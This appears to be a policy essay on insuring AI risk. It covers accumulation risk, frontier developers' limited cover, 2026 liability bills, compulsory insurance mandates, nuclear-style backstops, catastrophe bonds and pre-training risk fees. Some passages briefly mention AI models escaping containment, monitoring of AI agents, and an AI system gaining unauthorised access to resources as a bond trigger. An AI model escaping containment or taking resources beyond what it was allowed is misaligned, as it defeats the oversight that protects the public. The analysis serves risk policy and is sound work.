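There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re insures buyers against models that perform worse than promised, Coalition covers some deepfake fraud, and specialists such as Armilla sell standalone AI policies. The highest limits are usually between $25 million and $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate users will need ten to a hundred times as much.

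Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type instead of accepting or rejecting AI as a whole. Their evidence came mostly from public marketing and filings, not signed contracts, so they treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit. Of the problems they studied, they consider only dependence on a few foundation models to be a new challenge for insurability. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon likewise told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't readily price a provider's mistake that hits many customers together.

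Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the foundation model provider. This would make ordinary AI cover easier to sell, because the insurer would cover independent losses and leave customers to bear those that hit many of them at once. But the exclusion may be hard to enforce. If an AI agent gives disastrous advice, the insurer must work out whether the model was faulty or the customer had set it up badly, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

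Insurers also have to decide what counts as one loss. Suppose one bad dataset causes similar errors for hundreds of a policyholder's clients. If the policy treats these errors as one event, one limit applies, but if it treats them as separate events, the insurer may owe far more. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers counted as one event or two.

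### Insurers that say nothing

Romanosky and Robinson divide insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. The third group is the largest, but the researchers give no count because they identified the insurers with exclusions from regulatory filings and inferred the third group by elimination. An insurer can also exclude AI losses in one kind of policy and not mention them in another.

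Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies as of March 2026. Both reports conclude that exclusions have not yet removed most AI cover, though they are not entirely independent evidence because Romanosky is an author of both. A customer with a silent policy may succeed in a claim, but only after a dispute over wording that predates the technology.

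Policies that don't mention AI can also hide accumulation risk, because an insurer that doesn't ask which models its customers use can't tell how many policies one defect would affect. Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, may also be overconfident. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported mature controls for autonomous agents.

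According to CSIS's summary of the Geneva Association's 2025 assessment, generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what buyers and insurers know. CSIS says in one passage that five other criteria are under strain, and in another that six are. It considers the information gap the most fundamental failure because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering.

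That is true of ordinary claims, but only partly true of shared ones. If insurers knew which customers relied on which model, they could limit how many they insured and charge for the concentration. But the largest possible loss would stay the same, and someone would still have to supply the capital to pay for it.

### Will AI cover grow as cyber cover did?

Some legal scholars think the worry about AI is overdone. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover AI liability silently and that explicit AI cover will grow from its tiny beginnings. Cyber insurance began in the same way, and they value it at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. (Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world, so the two figures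 must measure different things.)

This is a reasonable prediction for firms that use AI, because there are many of them, most of their mistakes are separate, and they want cover. More than 90% of business leaders in a Geneva Association survey said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The technology may also be getting safer to use. Trout and colleagues estimate that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy, and the worst incidents have become more serious, with families now suing over deaths.

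But cyber insurance doesn't show that insurers will cover AI catastrophes in which many losses share a cause, because cyber insurers exclude or limit cover for the worst such catastrophes. Even in an average breach at an insured company, insurance pays for only 28% of the losses. Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk, is no better as evidence, because insurers silently covered terrorism until the 2001 attacks and then began to exclude it. AI insurance could grow as large as cyber insurance and still leave most of a catastrophe uninsured.

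### Companies that build frontier models

Frontier developers, unlike their customers, are so few that pooling their risks leaves an insurer's yearly losses hard to predict. Suppose five developers each face a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Even if these losses are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $2.2 billion, more than four times the expected total of $500 million. An insurer that covered all five would need to be ready to pay $10 billion, because the chance of at least one loss is about 5% a year. If capital costs 8% a year, the insurer would charge each developer about $241 million a year, or 2.4 times that developer's expected loss of $100 million.

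That premium is high but not absurd, and an insurer could lower it by using the same capital to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes. If one cause could make all five developers liable at once, the multiple would rise to 8.3, as in the earlier example of a shared loss. Correlation therefore matters for developers too, but the size of a single loss is a serious obstacle even without it. The calculation also assumes that the odds are known to be 1%, but nobody knows the odds for frontier AI.

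Developers' actual cover is much smaller. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a broader warning that individual insurers, and even the industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. A leading developer has therefore told investors not to rely on insurance in the worst case, although this is not a forecast, because companies have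 a legal incentive to list every serious danger in a prospectus.

Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum. If one defect or ruling triggered many of these promises at once, Anthropic would have to cover losses from many companies.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

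## Can compulsory insurance still make frontier developers safer?

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could order. Its owners can lose only what the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. They also have little reason to insure against such harm voluntarily, because they would be paying to compensate victims whom they could otherwise leave unpaid. A compulsory policy would make a frontier developer pay for some of this risk in advance. It would also give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's work, because the insurer's own money would be at stake.

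The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for frontier developers, and Trout and the law professor Gabriel Weil have argued for it in detail. Trout adds that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would give them an outsider's estimate of that danger.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares insurers with independent verification organisations, private auditors that several American bills would license to check AI developers. A developer would usually choose and pay its own auditor, much as companies issuing securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors therefore win more business by being lenient, whereas insurers that are lenient have to pay more claims. Fire insurers needed honest tests of electrical equipment, so they backed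 the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894.

### Bills in 2026

No American law in force in early December 2026 appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, and the year's main bills rely on other tools. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil says Congress would have to amend the act to connect verification to insurance. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

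Other proposals would expand liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to be liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, even if they took reasonable care (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). It would apply to disasters that, for example, kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The institute's summary lists no insurance requirement, although the institute warns that one failure could cause more harm than any insurer could absorb.

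A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so a mandate would work poorly while it is unclear what developers owe. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who must pay when an AI agent causes harm. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would protect developers from civil liability for catastrophes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). If it became law, developers would have much less liability to insure.

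### How much of a catastrophe would a policy carry?

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Trout suggests a compulsory policy limit of about $2 billion, which would cover only $2 million of that expected harm. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it would lose all of them in the disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. Victims and taxpayers would bear the remaining $898 million.

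The policy in this example doesn't make the developer any less judgment-proof, because its limit is far below the developer's assets, so it covers only losses the developer could have paid itself. A $2 billion mandate would make smaller developers better able to pay, but for the richest ones the case for a mandate depends on correcting their overconfidence and on the insurer's inspections.

The premium would also change very little with the risk of such a disaster. If capital costs 8% a year, fully backing the policy costs about $150 million a year, nearly all of it for the capital. If the developer halved the chance of disaster, the expected harm would fall by $500 million a year but the premium by less than $1 million.

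Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums and aims the mandate at more likely harms, which he calls the "insurable layer." For the extreme risks, he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones.

Weil also argues that many precautions, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring AI agents closely, would reduce the risk of both ordinary insured losses and disasters. In July 2026 a breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which Weil expects would also contribute to the worst scenarios. The argument is convincing for escapes and thefts, but weaker for a danger that may cause no small losses first, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. An insurer worried about likely claims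 would have little reason to demand precautions against that danger.

### Would insurers improve safety?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do much to reduce many of the more likely harms either. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where many insurers still judge a customer's security from a questionnaire and most premiums depend on the customer's revenue or industry. A company that improves its security therefore often gets no reduction in its premium.

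Cyber insurers require measures such as encryption, but they have little evidence about which ones work best. Even their claims records can omit which safeguards a victim had, because the lawyers insurers provide sometimes don't want to create evidence for a later lawsuit. An insurer that inspects its customers too closely may also lose them to a competitor. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help their customers limit liability without making those customers' systems much safer.

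Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price the differences between developers, but distinguishes how carefully a company acts from how much it does. A premium based on the scale of a developer's operations wouldn't reward care, but it would make expansion more expensive, and Trout thinks competition is probably pushing developers to expand too fast. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard.

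Coarse pricing can restrain risky activity in principle, but at the proposed limit the effect would be small. If five developers each paid $150 million a year, the total of $750 million would be less than 0.2% of what technology companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure, which Trout and colleagues put at $400 billion a year. Trout also says the major developers could afford the premiums. If so, the premiums are unlikely to slow them much.

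A better reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that frontier developers would face a different kind of insurance market. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers. A single insurer with five large customers could study each of them closely, as American Nuclear Insurers does, and the developers couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer.

But even an insurer with a monopoly would have to find out which AI safeguards work. Trout warns that it might also prefer low standards if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so better practice at one developer could make the insurer's other customers liable. This is one reason Trout favours strict liability.

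Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect the missing data, and they praise a 2025 California law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance scheme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers must estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.

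An AI version would probably be cheap, since the government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole terrorism programme. It could show insurers which policies one disaster would affect. But the exercise estimates a disaster's cost but not its probability, and insurers need both to set a premium.

### Two kinds of mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. Under a broad, shallow mandate, many AI developers and users would have to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if the law allowed, and mostly wait for claims before working out the right price. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own and which would do little to challenge their judgment.

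The narrow, deep version would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, with policy limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures among AI agents. Developers could not use captives to satisfy the law, and their insurers would need strong financial ratings.

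Insurers willing to sell such a policy are hard to find. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber cover typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects supply to fail for limits much above $500 million.

A mandate could then stop frontier development altogether, which Trout wants to avoid. Weil is less worried and argues that a developer that can't afford the premium for its practices should slow down or change them. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the developer's own risk, but if no insurer will sell the policy at any price, even the most careful developer would have to stop.

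Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening them with a compulsory insurers' pool if they don't. Members of the mutual would share any surplus, lend it their engineers and pay for one another's accidents, so they would have the same reason as reactor owners to police one another. The state would force insurers to provide cover jointly through the pool, known as a joint underwriting association. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and probably to invest less in preventing losses.

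Either body would probably have a monopoly, which is consistent with the argument for close inspection. It would also create demand for specialists in AI insurance, such as Trout's employer.

A mutual could inspect its members more easily than it could cover their losses. Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of its capacity, so much of the money would have to come from the developers. They could share the cost of one member's accident, but not the cost of a flaw common to all their models.

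### Backstops modelled on nuclear power

CSIS and Trout and colleagues both recommend a layered scheme like the one for nuclear accidents, in which the government covers the largest losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but introduce it in stages. In return for this coverage, the government could demand better security, more transparency or payments from developers. Trout and colleagues suggest the government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

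The main objection is moral hazard. If the government charged too little for its layer, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest developers, and the government would have to set that charge for the losses that private insurers find hardest to price. Some of the scheme's supporters also have interests in it. Fathom, which promotes licensed AI verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing them. Contributors to the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues include employees of insurers, Fathom, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

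Nuclear power is a poor model for most uses of AI. A reactor stays at a known site, so an insurer can send engineers to inspect it and estimate which homes and businesses an accident would affect. A foundation model may run inside thousands of companies that each use it differently. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and alter it where inspectors have no access.

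The comparison works better for the handful of companies that train frontier models. An insurer knows who they are and could inspect their security and testing before a release. As with reactor owners, a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of the others, so each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Weil would strengthen that reason by making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes.

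However, the nuclear industry's layer of roughly $15 billion is spread over about 95 reactors. To match it, five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each. Even then, the layer would cover only $15 million of the $1 billion of expected harm in the earlier example. A disaster that frightened customers and investors away from AI would also make it harder for the surviving developers to pay.

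### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the missing capital. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds that pay out after a defined AI disaster. Each developer would pay investors a basic rate plus a surcharge based on independent assessments of its safety.

Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a further four to six times that amount, so the bonds cost 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million in coverage. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

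Even $5 billion is only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. Investors may also dislike the bonds because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares just when they lost their bonds. Hurricanes, by contrast, have little connection to the stock market. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but doing so would use up some of the bonds' return.

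The payout rules are also hard to write. If the bonds pay only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. Bonds that pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would pay faster but might miss a real disaster or pay for a harmless event. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their risks than investors do, so someone would still have to do costly assessments before the bonds are sold.

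### Charging for the risk without insurers

Trout earlier proposed that the government insure developers directly. Anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster was. The fees would help fund safety research.

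To encourage honest answers, Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicts that 20% will answer "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each expert earns the most by answering honestly if enough of the others are honest too. A developer still has a reason to understate its own risk, so officials could ignore its answers when setting its fee.

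The government can borrow after a disaster, so it doesn't need to charge for idle capital. In the earlier example, the fee could equal the full expected harm of $1 billion a year. A developer that halved the risk would then save $500 million, compared with less than $1 million on a $2 billion private policy, so it would have a far stronger incentive to do so.

The weakness is that honest experts can still be wrong. The fee would be $100 million if they put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.01%, and $10 billion if they put it at 1%. Fifty years without a disaster would be more likely than not under either estimate, so experts would be very slow to correct a mistake from experience.

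Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller accident shows that a developer nearly caused a catastrophe. Suppose the developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster also has a 10% yearly chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If a court charged $10 billion for each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion a year, which equals the expected yearly harm from the disaster. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay that judgment.

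Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents beforehand, and juries would estimate erratically how close a disaster had been. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety improvements. The threat of a $10 billion penalty would give them a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would need strict reporting rules. It would also make developers harder to insure, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would have the opposite effect.

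### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Some harms would exceed even a government's ability to pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. In the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction or a disaster that destroyed the legal system. Trout likewise says that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

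A promise of compensation is worthless in these cases, so any incentive has to take effect before the disaster. Trout's fee could still provide one, because developers pay it before training a model. But officials would have to put a dollar value on extinction. At $1,000 trillion, a 0.1% yearly chance would imply a fee of $1 trillion a year. No developer could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban, and a government that believed the estimate could restrict the training directly.
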